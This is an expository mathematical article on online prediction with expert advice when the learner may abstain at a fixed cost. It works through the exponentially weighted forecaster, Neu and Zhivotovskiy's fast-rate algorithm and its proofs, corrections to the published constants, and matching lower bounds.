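# Fast rates for online prediction when abstention carries a fixed cost

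## Online prediction, regret and the option to abstain

Online prediction with expert advice is a problem in learning theory in which a learner predicts a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes one at a time. Before each prediction, the learner sees the answers given by a fixed, finite set of prediction rules, called experts. An expert can be anything from a weather model to the rule "always answer yes". The learner does not know beforehand which expert will do best, and it aims to make only a few more mistakes than the best one. In the standard problem, the worst-case gap between the learner's mistakes and the best expert's grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The gap stops growing if the learner may abstain and each abstention counts as slightly less than half a mistake, which is the average loss from a random guess.

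### The protocol and the regret

Let N be the number of experts and T the number of rounds, and code each outcome, or label, as 0 or 1. A round goes as follows:

1. The learner sees the predictions of all N experts, each of them 0 or 1.
2. The learner predicts 0 or 1, and it may flip coins to decide.
3. The environment reveals the correct label.
4. The learner loses 1 if its prediction was wrong and nothing if it was right. Each expert's losses accumulate in the same way.

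The protocol assumes nothing about where the labels come from. Statistics usually assumes that all cases are independent draws from a single distribution, so that past cases resemble future ones. This assumption fails easily. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of congestion on a network link, which stops being true once operators reroute traffic because of it. In online prediction, the environment, meaning whatever produces the labels, may be a coin, a fixed list, or an opponent that picks the labels to hurt the learner. The opponent may know the learner's whole method, but not the learner's coin flips for the current round.

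Such an opponent can make the labels unpredictable, so no theorem can usefully limit the learner's raw number of mistakes. A theorem can still limit the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. In symbols, the expected regret is

R_T = max over i of E[L_T − L_(T,i)],

where L_T is the learner's total loss after T rounds, L_(T,i) is the number of mistakes of expert i, and the average E runs over the learner's own coin flips. This is a relative guarantee and sometimes a weak one. If the best expert in the set is wrong two times in five, a learner with small regret will be wrong about that often too.

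The coin flips are indispensable. Against a learner that does not use them, the environment can work out each prediction in advance and reveal the opposite label, which makes T mistakes in T rounds. Now suppose that one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Exactly one of them is right in every round, so the better of the two makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the regret is at least T/2. (An option to abstain does not remove the need for randomness.)

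### The exponentially weighted forecaster

A learner should give more weight to the experts that have done well so far, but not shift weight so abruptly that an opponent can exploit the change. The standard method, the exponentially weighted forecaster, goes back to work around 1990 by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and, independently, by Vladimir Vovk. Every expert starts with weight 1, and the forecaster multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η) each time that expert makes a mistake, where η > 0 is the learning rate. An expert that has made m mistakes therefore has weight e^(−ηm). In each round the forecaster computes the vote share p, the weighted fraction of experts that predict 1, and predicts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If experts with 70% of the total weight predict 1 and the label is 0, the forecaster's expected loss in that round is 0.7.

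Its guarantee holds for every sequence of labels and every learning rate. In the form that Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, give it, with natural logarithms,

R_T ≤ (log N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of finding the best expert among N. If η is small the weights move slowly, and bad experts keep their influence for a long time. The second term is the cost of reacting too sharply, up to η/8 in each round. Choosing η = √(8 log N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

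R_T ≤ √((T/2) log N).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by roughly 6%, and the regret is at most 152 mistakes. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, rising only to 215 with 10,000 of them. It grows faster with the number of rounds. With 100 experts and a million rounds it is about 1,520, which is less regret per round but a larger total. Regret of order √(T log N) is the slow rate. It results from the term ηT/8, because of which η has to be smaller when there are more rounds. Without that term, η could stay constant and the regret would never exceed (log N)/η.

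### Why fair coins force the slow rate

No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even with just the two constant experts, one predicting 0 and the other 1. Suppose a fair coin decides each label. Whatever the learner predicts, it is wrong with probability one half in every round, so it expects T/2 mistakes. Each expert also expects T/2. But regret compares the learner with whichever expert makes fewer mistakes, and T coin flips rarely split evenly. On average, the better expert makes about √(T/(2π)), or 0.4√T, fewer mistakes than T/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner expects 5,000 mistakes and the better expert about 4,960.

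This is an average over all possible label sequences, so for any learner some sequence must produce at least that much regret, and an adversarial environment can choose it.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, credit the two-expert construction to Thomas Cover's work of 1965 and show which rounds produce the regret. While one expert is ahead, the next flip is as likely to count against it as for it, so on average the leader gains nothing on the learner. When the experts are tied, whichever is right in the next round takes the lead without a mistake, while the learner makes half a mistake on average. Each tie therefore adds one half to the expected regret, and a run of T fair flips contains about 0.8√T ties on average, which gives the 0.4√T again.

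This lower bound can also be achieved for two experts. Cover found an algorithm whose regret never exceeds √(T/2π) + ½, but it needs heavy computation beforehand. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, come within a small constant of that bound using a fixed amount of work per round. The exponentially weighted forecaster has a weaker guarantee of about 0.59√T, so a better algorithm can improve the constant but not the √T rate.

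If each of N experts guesses by flipping its own coin, the luckiest makes about √((T/2) log N) fewer mistakes than the average over T rounds when N and T are large. This lead grows with N and exactly matches the regret bound that the forecaster guarantees. Orabona (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, proves a lower bound of the same order for finite N and T, whereas earlier results held only in the limit.

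There is nothing to learn from a fair coin. The learner falls behind the luckier expert only because it has to keep answering.

### Abstaining at a price

Suppose the learner may also abstain in any round and incur a fixed loss c, where a mistake has loss 1. The rest of the protocol is unchanged, so the learner still sees the correct label after abstaining. The experts cannot abstain, so the benchmark, the set of rules that regret compares the learner with, is also unchanged. Abstaining is useful only if c is below one half, because the learner can always guess by flipping a coin, which has an expected loss of one half.

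Abstention changes the fair-coin example even at c = 0.49. A learner that abstains in every round has a loss of 0.49T, and its average regret is about 0.4√T − 0.01T. This peaks at roughly 4 mistakes near round 400 and drops below zero after about 1,600 rounds, when the learner is on average ahead of the better expert. The difficulty is knowing when to abstain, because a learner that always does so still loses 0.49 per round when one expert is nearly always right.

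C. K. Chow settled this in 1970 for a learner that knows the probability of each label. Predicting the likelier label costs, on average, one minus its probability. Abstaining costs c. So the learner should abstain when the likelier label has probability below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) puts the rule as a band: for a case with description x and label Y, abstain when

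c ≤ Pr(Y = 1 | x) ≤ 1 − c.

On the edges of the band, predicting and abstaining have the same expected loss. At c = 0.2 the learner needs 80% confidence to predict, and any confidence above that, whether 88% or 96%, leads to the same decision. At c = 0.49 the learner abstains only when its confidence is below 51%, so it predicts in nearly every case unless many of the labels are close to coin flips.

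Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, suggest a practical interpretation of the abstention cost, in which the learner refers the case to somebody whose decision may be only marginally better than a random guess. The learner then cannot simply refer every case, because its total loss would be hardly better than that of guessing.

Chow's rule cannot be applied directly in the online game because it assumes that the label probability is known, and an arbitrary environment may have no such probability.

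### Older routes to fast rates

A fast rate is regret that does not grow with T, or grows only as log T. Researchers knew several ways to achieve it before they considered abstention, but all of them restrict the problem.

The simplest assumption is that at least one of the N experts never errs. The learner then follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of these experts are eliminated, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes however long the game lasts. With 100 experts, it makes at most six.

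Another approach is to change the loss function. The learner predicts any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance between that number and the label. Against fair coin flips, predicting ½ now gives a loss of ¼ in every round, while a constant expert still has an average loss of ½, so hedging helps. Vovk, and later David Haussler, Jyrki Kivinen and Warmuth, proved that a loss function with enough curvature allows regret of order log N, even without coin flips. Counting mistakes gives a loss with no such curvature. A learner that predicts 1 with probability p has an expected loss of |p − y| when the label is y, which is linear in p, so hedging at p = ½ still gives an expected loss of ½.

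The remaining route is a margin condition, an assumption that labels are rarely, or never, close to a coin flip. It belongs to the setting with random data, in which cases are independent draws from one distribution. The strictest version, due to Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec, keeps every label at a fixed distance from even odds. For some h > 0 and almost every case x,

|2 Pr(Y = 1 | x) − 1| ≥ h.

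With h = 0.02, the likelier label always has a probability of at least 51%, which excludes the interior of the band where Chow's rule abstains at c = 0.49. Massart's condition also requires the set of rules to contain the best possible rule. The VC dimension d of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. According to Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, the excess error over the best rule in the set after learning from n examples shrinks like √(d/n) in general and like d/(hn) under Massart's condition, up to logarithmic factors.

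Alexandre Tsybakov's condition tolerates some near coin flips as long as they are rare. There are constants β > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 such that, for every t > 0,

Pr(|Pr(Y = 1 | X) − ½| < t) ≤ β t^(α/(1−α)).

At α = 0 the right-hand side is the constant β, so the condition always holds when β is at least 1. As α approaches 1, cases near even odds almost disappear.

The Bernstein condition, which Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson introduced in 2006, concerns the experts' losses instead of the label probabilities. Write ℓ_i for the loss of expert i on a random case and ℓ_* for the loss of the best expert. The condition, in its usual form, is that for some constant B and some α between 0 and 1, every expert i satisfies

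E[(ℓ_i − ℓ_*)²] ≤ B (E[ℓ_i − ℓ_*])^α.

When losses are 0 or 1, the left-hand side of the Bernstein condition is the probability that the two experts disagree. An expert that is almost as good as the best one must therefore almost always agree with it. The two constant experts facing a fair coin violate the condition as badly as possible, because they have equal expected loss and never agree. Wouter Koolen, Peter Grünwald and Tim van Erven showed in 2016 that when the data are random and the condition holds, online regret is of order (log N)^(1/(2−α)) · T^((1−α)/(2−α)). This gives the slow rate at α = 0 and log N at α = 1.

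All these conditions are assumptions about the world that a learner usually cannot check before it starts, and a hostile environment may violate them. The requirement that the set contain the best possible rule also matters. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy point to earlier results in which the slow rate persists without it, even when the labels contain no noise.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that, for any abstention cost c below one half, a slightly modified exponentially weighted forecaster with N experts has expected regret of at most (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)), whatever labels the environment chooses. With 100 experts and an abstention cost of 0.49, the bound is about 115 mistakes, regardless of the number of rounds.

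## The algorithm and why its regret stops growing

The ordinary exponentially weighted forecaster predicts 1 with probability equal to the vote share p. At p = 0.7, this is the same as predicting 1 outright with probability 0.4 and otherwise predicting the result of a fair coin toss. Each toss has an expected loss of 0.5, so a learner that can abstain at a cost of 0.49 saves 0.01 on average by abstaining whenever the forecaster would have tossed the coin. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm makes this substitution and otherwise differs from the ordinary forecaster only in its choice of the learning rate η.

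Even a saving of 0.01 per abstention is enough to change how regret grows, because the forecaster's regret builds up in the rounds where the experts disagree, and the learner abstains in those same rounds. With a suitable η, the saving offsets the added regret in every round.

### The algorithm in steps

Every expert starts with weight 1, and η stays fixed throughout. A round then goes as follows:

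1. The learner sees the experts' predictions and computes the vote share p.
2. It abstains with probability 2·min(p, 1 − p).
3. If it does not abstain, it predicts the majority label, which is 1 if p is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.
4. The environment reveals the correct label, and the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η). It does this whether or not it abstained.

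The learner always abstains when the experts split evenly by weight and never abstains when they are unanimous. At p = 0.95 it abstains one time in ten. The abstention cost c enters the algorithm only through η, which must be smaller the closer c is to one half. Two learners with the same vote share therefore abstain equally often, even if c is 0.3 for one and 0.49 for the other.

The randomised rule differs from Chow's rule with the vote share p in place of the label's probability. At c = 0.49 and p = 0.52, that version of Chow's rule would always predict the majority label. If the environment then reveals the minority label, the learner loses 1 while the experts lose 0.52 on average, and an opponent can make this happen repeatedly. The vote share summarises the experts' past performance and does not estimate the probability of the next label. The randomised rule abstains with probability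 0.96 at p = 0.52, so its expected loss is at most about 0.51 whichever label comes up.

### The expected loss in one round

Let r be the share of the weight on experts who are wrong in the current round. If the label is 0, the experts predicting 1 are wrong and r = p. If the label is 1, r = 1 − p. The ordinary forecaster's expected loss is r.

For the abstaining learner there are two cases. If the majority is right, r is at most ½. The learner abstains with probability 2r and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is

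2rc = r − (1 − 2c)r.

If the majority is wrong, r is at least ½. The learner abstains with probability 2(1 − r) and otherwise loses 1, which gives

2(1 − r)c + 1 − 2(1 − r) = r − (1 − 2c)(1 − r).

One formula covers both cases:

expected loss = r − (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r).

The term after the minus sign is the saving from abstention. At c = 0.49 it is 0.02·min(r, 1 − r), which is at most 0.01 and is zero when the experts agree. The learner cannot compute r in advance, because r depends on the label, but it does not need to.

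### The mix loss as a budget

The proof compares the learner's loss with another quantity, the mix loss, which measures how much the total weight of the experts shrinks in a round. The wrong experts have a share r of the weight and shrink by the factor e^(−η), while the others keep their weight. The total therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − r + r·e^(−η), and the mix loss is

m(r) = −(1/η)·log(1 − r + r·e^(−η)).

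The logarithm and the division by η express the shrinkage in units of mistakes, so the mix loss is 1 if every expert is wrong and 0 if every expert is right.

Shrinkage factors multiply from round to round, so mix losses add up. The total weight starts at N. If it is W after T rounds, then

m(r_1) + m(r_2) + … + m(r_T) = (1/η)·log(N/W).

An expert i that has made L_i mistakes still has weight e^(−η·L_i), and W is at least as large as the weight of any one expert. Replacing W by e^(−η·L_i) gives

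m(r_1) + … + m(r_T) ≤ L_i + (log N)/η.

The total weight is always at least the weight of any single expert, including the best one, so the sum of the mix losses exceeds the best expert's mistakes by at most (log N)/η. This bound holds for any number of rounds and any sequence of labels.

It follows that the regret is at most (log N)/η plus the sum, over all rounds, of the learner's expected loss minus the mix loss. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) gives this as the standard way to bound the regret of exponential weights. For the ordinary forecaster, the difference in each round is r − m(r), which is positive whenever the experts disagree and can come close to η/8. Over T rounds these differences add up to at most ηT/8, the term that forces the slow rate. If the learner's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss, the regret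 is at most (log N)/η, however many rounds are played.

### Why the loss stays below the mix loss

Plotted against r, the learner's expected loss consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 0) to (½, c) with slope 2c and one from there to (1, 1) with slope 2(1 − c). The mix loss is a smooth convex curve that also runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

A convex curve never falls below any of its tangents, so it is enough to compare the tangents at the two ends with the segments. At r = 0, the tangent must be at least as steep as the segment that starts there. At r = 1, the tangent must be no steeper than the segment that ends there, because both lines pass through (1, 1) and the less steep one is higher to the left of that point.

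The slope of the mix loss at r = 0 is (1 − e^(−η))/η. This is at least 1 − η/2, and therefore at least 2c if

η ≤ 2(1 − 2c).

Its slope at r = 1 is (e^η − 1)/η. As a power series,

(e^η − 1)/η = 1 + η/2 + η²/6 + η³/24 + … ≤ 1 + η/2 + η²/4 + η³/8 + … = 1/(1 − η/2),

and the right-hand side is at most 2(1 − c) if

η ≤ (1 − 2c)/(1 − c).

For c below one half this limit is slightly lower than 2(1 − 2c), so a learning rate that meets it satisfies both requirements. At c = 0.49 the two limits are 0.0392 and 0.04. With η = (1 − 2c)/(1 − c), the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss in every round, and summing over the rounds gives

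R_T ≤ (log N)/η = (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)) + ½ log N.

This is a fast rate because the bound does not depend on T. It holds even if the environment chooses each label after seeing all the learner's past coin flips. The weights depend only on the experts' records, so the comparison with the mix loss holds in each round whatever happened before it. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy had found a similar gain from abstention for random data a year earlier, with a different proof.

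Neu and Zhivotovskiy state the theorem with η = 2(1 − 2c) and without the ½ log N. Their constant is attainable, but only with a small change to the abstention probability.

### What the saving pays for

For small η, the ordinary forecaster's loss exceeds the mix loss by roughly

(η/2)·r(1 − r).

This is the loss added by hedging, which means spreading weight over experts that disagree. It is largest when they split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. With η = 2(1 − 2c), hedging adds about (1 − 2c)·r(1 − r), while abstention saves (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r). The saving is larger whenever the experts disagree, because r(1 − r) is the smaller share multiplied by the larger share, which is below 1.

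Abstaining avoids enough loss to offset the extra loss from hedging, so the learning rate η can stay fixed however long the game lasts. In the ordinary game nothing offsets that extra loss, so a longer game requires a lower η.

In a round with c = 0.49, η = 0.04 and p = 0.8, the learner abstains with probability 0.4 and predicts 1 with probability 0.6.

| | Majority right (r = 0.2) | Majority wrong (r = 0.8) |
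|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster's expected loss | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Mix loss | 0.197 | 0.797 |
| Abstaining learner's expected loss | 0.196 | 0.796 |

In both columns, the hedging cost is about 0.003 and abstention reduces the loss by 0.004. If the majority was wrong, its members lose about 4% of their weight, and the vote share in the next round is 0.794 if everyone makes the same predictions. The differences are small, but the ordinary forecaster exceeds its budget by 0.003 in every round like this one, while the abstaining learner stays within its budget.

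An opponent therefore has difficulty causing regret. If it makes the experts agree, the learner agrees with them and has the same loss, and if it divides them, the learner abstains more often and avoids more loss.

The fair-coin game with two constant experts shows the same effect over many rounds. Let c and η again be 0.49 and 0.04. The learner always abstains when the experts are tied, 54% of the time when one leads by 25 mistakes, and less than 4% of the time when one leads by 100. The experts' records stay close often enough that abstaining lowers the learner's average loss by about 0.55√T in a long game, while the better expert, by luck, averages about 0.4√T fewer mistakes than T/2. Over a million rounds these amounts are about 530 and 400, so the learner finishes roughly 130 ahead of the better expert.

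The figure 0.55 does not depend on c as long as η = 2(1 − 2c) and the game is long enough. Halving 1 − 2c halves the saving on each abstention, but it also halves η, so the learner abstains at leads up to twice as large.

The regret stops growing because the expected loss bends at r = ½. The loss is otherwise linear, and the bend comes from turning p into a choice between predicting and abstaining. Neu and Zhivotovskiy point out that the learner's ability to abstain, which the experts lack, cannot be the whole explanation, because abstaining is only marginally better than guessing. Earlier work used the mix-loss argument for losses with curvature, such as the squared loss. To their knowledge, Neu and Zhivotovskiy were the first to use it without any assumption about the loss function itself.

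### The constant in the published theorem

At the published learning rate, η = 2(1 − 2c), the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss when the majority is right, but it can exceed the mix loss when nearly all the weight is on wrong experts. In that case, the approximation (η/2)·r(1 − r) slightly understates the extra loss from hedging, and abstaining reduces the loss by only just enough to match the approximation. For example, when c = 0.25 (so η = 1) and r = 0.9, the learner's expected loss is 0.850 and the mix loss is 0.841.

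An environment can exploit this by making ten experts right in turn, one per round, while the other nine are wrong. After ten rounds every expert has made nine mistakes and all the weights are equal again. At c = 0.25 and η = 1, the learner's expected loss over these ten rounds is 9.078, so its regret increases by 0.078 with each cycle. By round 300 the regret exceeds (log 10)/(2(1 − 2c)), which is 2.3, and it keeps growing. At the lower rate η = (1 − 2c)/(1 − c), here two thirds, the learner's expected loss over the same ten rounds is 8.91, less than each expert's loss of 9.

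The defect has little effect when the cost of abstaining is nearly half the cost of a mistake. With c = 0.49 and 1,000 experts that take turns in the same way, the published learning rate adds about 0.00025 to the regret every thousand rounds. The regret would exceed the published bound only after about 700 million rounds.

Abstaining slightly more often removes the problem without lowering η. If s = min(p, 1 − p) is the minority's share of the weight, the learner abstains with probability m(s)/c, or always if m(s) is greater than c. This raises the abstention probability from 40% to 40.2% at c = 0.49, η = 0.04 and p = 0.8, and from 20% to 26% at c = 0.25, η = 1 and p = 0.9.

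To see that this works, suppose first that m(s) is at most c. If the majority is right, the expected loss is c·m(s)/c = m(s), which equals the mix loss. If the majority is wrong, the expected loss is 1 − ((1 − c)/c)·m(s), and the mix loss is m(1 − s). The learner therefore needs

m(1 − s) + ((1 − c)/c)·m(s) ≥ 1.

The left-hand side is convex in s and equals 1 at s = 0, so it stays at or above 1 if it does not start by falling. Its slope at s = 0 is

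((1 − e^(−η))/η)·((1 − c)/c − e^η),

which is not negative as long as η ≤ log((1 − c)/c). For every c between 0 and ½ this limit is higher than 2(1 − 2c), so the published learning rate meets it. In the remaining case, where m(s) is greater than c, the learner abstains and loses c, which is below the mix loss for either label. Summing the mix losses as before gives

R_T ≤ (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)).

Vovk introduced the idea of choosing a prediction whose loss is at most the mix loss for every possible label. Neu and Zhivotovskiy suggest that his method, the Aggregating Forecaster, might improve their rates. The improvement is small. Raising η to its limit gives the bound (log N)/log((1 − c)/c), which for 1,000 experts at c = 0.25 is 6.3 instead of 6.9. At c = 0.49 the two bounds are practically equal.

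### How large the bound is and when to use it

With 1,000 experts, log N is about 6.9. The slow-rate bound √((T/2) log N) is then 1,858 mistakes after a million rounds. The fast bounds are the same for every T:

| Abstention cost c | (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)) | With ½ log N added | Rounds after which the bound in the second column is below the slow-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 1,727 | 1,730 | 863,000 |
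| 0.49 | 173 | 176 | 8,600 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 21 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

The second column applies to the abstention probability m(s)/c, and the third to the simpler 2·min(p, 1 − p) with its slightly lower learning rate. For 1,000 experts, the two bounds always differ by about 3.5 mistakes. Both increase rapidly as c approaches one half. No algorithm can avoid this increase, because Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove a lower bound of the same order.

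A fast rate is not always the better guarantee. At c = 0.49 with 1,000 experts, a game of 2,000 rounds has a slow-rate bound of 83 mistakes, less than half of 173. In general the fast bound becomes the smaller one when

T ≥ (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)²).

A learner that knows T can choose η by comparing T with that number of rounds. If T is at least that large, the learner should use η = 2(1 − 2c) and abstain with probability m(s)/c. If T is smaller, it should use η = √(8 log N / T), as the ordinary forecaster does, and abstain with probability 2·min(p, 1 − p). The slow-rate bound still holds in these shorter games because abstaining at a cost below one half never raises the expected loss above r.

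Neu and Zhivotovskiy set the learning rate slightly differently, to the larger of 2(1 − 2c) and √(8 log N / T), and state that the regret is then at most the smaller of the two bounds. But √(8 log N / T) remains the larger value until T reaches 2(log N)/(1 − 2c)², which is four times the length at which the learning rate should switch. In the example with 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, games of about 8,600 to 34,500 rounds therefore still use the slow-rate setting, and the proof guarantees only the slow-rate bound for them. That bound reaches 345 at the upper end of the range, twice the fast bound. The error affects only the constant, and regret of order (log N)/(1 − 2c), as in the paper's abstract, is still achievable.

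### A learner that does not know the abstention cost

All these settings require the learner to know c, and choosing between them also requires knowing T. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (Van der Hoeven, 2020) removes both requirements. Its learner also abstains with probability 2·min(p, 1 − p), but it takes its weights from AdaHedge, a version of exponential weights that lowers its learning rate as the extra loss from hedging accumulates.

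The proof balances the cost of hedging directly against the saving and does not need the comparison with the mix loss. Let V be the sum of r(1 − r) over all rounds, which measures how much the experts disagreed in total. If a learner with AdaHedge's weights predicts without abstaining, its regret is at most

2√(V log N) + (4/3) log N + 2.

Abstention saves (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r) in each round, which is at least (1 − 2c)·r(1 − r), so the total saving is at least (1 − 2c)V. The cost grows with the square root of V and the saving grows in proportion to V. The difference 2√(V log N) − (1 − 2c)V is therefore greatest at V = (log N)/(1 − 2c)², where it equals (log N)/(1 − 2c). Hence

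R_T ≤ (log N)/(1 − 2c) + (4/3) log N + 2.

With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, this comes to 357 mistakes, about twice the bound for a learner that knows c. But the learner has nothing to tune, and it also keeps a slow-rate guarantee. Since r(1 − r) is at most ¼, V is at most T/4, so the regret is also at most √(T log N) + (4/3) log N + 2. If the experts rarely disagree, V is small and the regret is lower still.

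The derivation also shows why the abstention cost c must be strictly less than half the loss from a mistake. At c = ½ the saving is zero, and only the square-root term remains. For c below ½, van der Hoeven and colleagues refine the argument by using only half of the saving to offset the loss from hedging. This doubles the leading term of the bound to 2(log N)/(1 − 2c), but the other half of the saving is subtracted from the regret bound, so a learner that abstains often enough must have a lower total loss than the best expert.

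## What the fast rate depends on

The fast rate requires three conditions, regardless of the number of possible labels: abstaining costs less than half as much as a mistake, the environment cannot predict the learner's next coin flip, and the experts never abstain. If any one of these fails, the worst-case regret again grows with the number of rounds.

### An abstention cost below one half

At c = ½, abstaining has the same expected loss as tossing a fair coin, so replacing every abstention with a coin toss leaves any learner's expected loss unchanged in every round. The modified learner plays the ordinary game, where two constant experts and fair-coin labels cause an expected regret of about 0.4√T, so the original learner has the same expected regret. The cost can exceed one half when the person who receives a referred case also makes mistakes. The regret is then at least as large, because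 the coin toss has a lower expected loss than abstaining.

The upper-bound proofs also fail at c = ½, because the benefit of abstaining is proportional to 1 − 2c and is therefore zero there. When van der Hoeven and colleagues bound the regret with high probability instead of on average, the term that makes the fast rate possible is again proportional to 1 − 2c. For random data, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy note that a cost of exactly ½ reduces the problem to ordinary classification, which has a slow rate.

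If the cost is just below one half, abstaining helps only over many rounds. At a cost of 0.499, it saves at most 0.001 per round compared with guessing. Over 10,000 rounds that is at most 10 mistakes, which is small compared with the slow-rate bound of 186 for 1,000 experts.

### Why regret must grow like (log N)/(1 − 2c)

The lower bound that Neu and Zhivotovskiy state covers every c from ¼ to ½, every N ≥ 2 and every T ≥ 4 log N. For some set of N experts, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times the smaller of

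(log N)/(1 − 2c) and √(T log N).

The proof converts the online learner into a batch learner, which learns from a fixed sample and then predicts a new case. The online learner plays through T labelled cases drawn independently from one distribution, and in each round it has a rule for predicting the next case. The batch learner picks one of these T rules at random, so its expected loss on a new case equals the online learner's average loss per round. If every batch learner has an expected loss at least X/T above the best expert's, then every online learner has regret of at least X.

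The next step gives abstention a numerical value. Code the two labels as −½ and ½ and an abstention as 0, the midpoint between them, and measure loss by

|y − ŷ|^q, with q = log₂(1/c).

If the two labels are coded as 0 and 1 and an abstention as ½, the loss can be written as the distance between prediction and label raised to a power q. A correct prediction has loss 0, a wrong one has loss 1, and an abstention has loss (½)^q, which is set equal to the abstention cost c. At c = ½, q is 1 and the loss has no curvature. At c = 0.49, q is about 1.03, and at c = ¼, q is 2, which gives the squared loss. Lowering the abstention cost therefore has the same effect as adding curvature to the loss, which is one of the older ways to get fast rates. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy had already coded abstention as the midpoint to prove their upper bound.

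For losses of this form, Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, proved lower bounds on the excess loss in batch learning. When q is close to 1, the bound is of the slow order √((log N)/T). Once q exceeds 1 + √(⌊log₂ N⌋/(4T)), the bound is of order (log N)/T times the larger of q/(90(q − 1)) and 1/e. For c between ¼ and ½, 1 − 2c is between 0.35 and 0.69 times q − 1, so 1/(q − 1) equals 1/(1 − 2c) up to a constant factor.

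This last step has a gap. Experts in the online game must answer 0 or 1, so the lower bound has to come from a problem in which the best predictor also outputs 0 or 1. Neu and Zhivotovskiy say that Audibert's problem meets this condition because each case completely determines its label. But Audibert uses such labels only for the factor 1/e. In that argument, some kinds of case are so rare that the sample misses any given one with probability about 1/e, and the batch learner then has to guess its label. The resulting bound is of order log N, without the factor 1/(1 − 2c). For the factor q/(90(q − 1)), Audibert uses noisy labels. The best predictor then lies strictly between 0 and 1, and experts in the online game can't output such values.

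A direct derivation shows that the stated order is still correct. Suppose there are two constant experts, one predicting 0 and the other 1. A fair coin flip, hidden from the learner, picks the favoured expert, and each label then matches that expert's prediction with probability 3/2 − 2c. At c = 0.49 this probability is 0.52, so the expected loss per round is 0.48 for following the favoured expert, 0.49 for abstaining and 0.52 for following the other expert. A learner that knew which expert was favoured would never abstain. But telling a 52% bias from a 48% one takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2c)² rounds, here 2,500, and during those rounds the learner's expected loss exceeds the favoured expert's by an amount of order 1 − 2c per round. The total excess is therefore of order 1/(1 − 2c).

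To make this exact, let π be the probability, given the labels so far, that the environment favours the expert that currently looks worse. Compared with the favoured expert, a learner that follows the better-looking expert has an expected extra loss of 2(1 − 2c)π, and one that abstains has an extra loss of (1 − 2c)/2. Since π is at most ½, both are at least (1 − 2c)π, and so is the extra loss from following the worse-looking expert. The average of π in a given round is the probability that a biased random walk is on the wrong side of zero, with ties counting half. Over an unlimited number of rounds these probabilities add up to exactly 1/(8(1 − 2c)²). The regret therefore approaches a value of at least

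1/(8(1 − 2c)),

which is 6.25 mistakes at c = 0.49. More than nine tenths of this amount builds up in the first 2,500 rounds.

For N experts, the lower-bound construction divides the game into ⌊log₂ N⌋ blocks and includes an expert for every way of choosing one constant answer per block. The environment chooses afresh which answer to favour in each block, so what the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next, and the regrets add up. With 1,000 experts there are nine blocks, and at c = 0.49 the regret approaches at least 56 mistakes in a long game. The upper bound is 173, so it is at most about three times too high. If the game is too short for blocks that long, the environment can use a stronger bias, of order √((log N)/T), and cause regret of order √(T log N).

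The derivation requires c ≥ ¼ because 3/2 − 2c is a probability and would exceed 1 for smaller c. Neu and Zhivotovskiy have the same restriction. A lower bound of order (log N)/(1 − 2c) would be false for very small c. At c = 0, a learner that always abstains has no loss and therefore no regret, but the bound would be of order log N. The improved upper bound, (log N)/log((1 − c)/c), also tends to zero as c does. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.01, it is about 1.5 mistakes.

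The learner still has some regret when c is below ¼. Even if every label in a block agrees with the favoured answer, the learner has to abstain or guess in the first round of the block, which adds at least c to its loss. This gives a lower bound of c log₂ N, again rounding the logarithm down, or 0.09 mistakes in the same example.

### Coin flips that the environment cannot foresee

A learner that may abstain still needs randomness. Suppose that it decides without coin flips and faces the two constant experts. Whenever it predicts, the environment reveals the opposite label, and whenever it abstains, the environment reveals 1. If the learner abstains k times in T rounds, its loss is

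ck + (T − k).

The expert that always predicts 1 is right in all k rounds with an abstention, so it makes at most T − k mistakes. The better of the two experts also makes at most T/2, as in the ordinary game. Now there are two cases:

- If k is at least T/2, comparing the learner with the expert that always predicts 1 gives a regret of at least ck, which is at least cT/2.
- If k is below T/2, comparing it with the better expert gives a regret of at least T/2 − (1 − c)k, which is more than cT/2.

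The regret is therefore at least cT/2 whatever the learner does. This argument is a version of one that Neu and Zhivotovskiy adapt from Cover's counterexample for the ordinary game. At c = 0.49, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,450, while the randomised learner's bound with two experts is about 17. Without the option to abstain, a deterministic learner's regret is at least 5,000, so abstention roughly halves the lower bound but leaves it proportional to T.

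Anyone who knows a deterministic learner's method can simulate the whole game beforehand and write down a fixed list of labels that has the same effect as reacting during the game. This also works against a learner that takes its coin flips from a random number generator if the environment can predict the generator's output.

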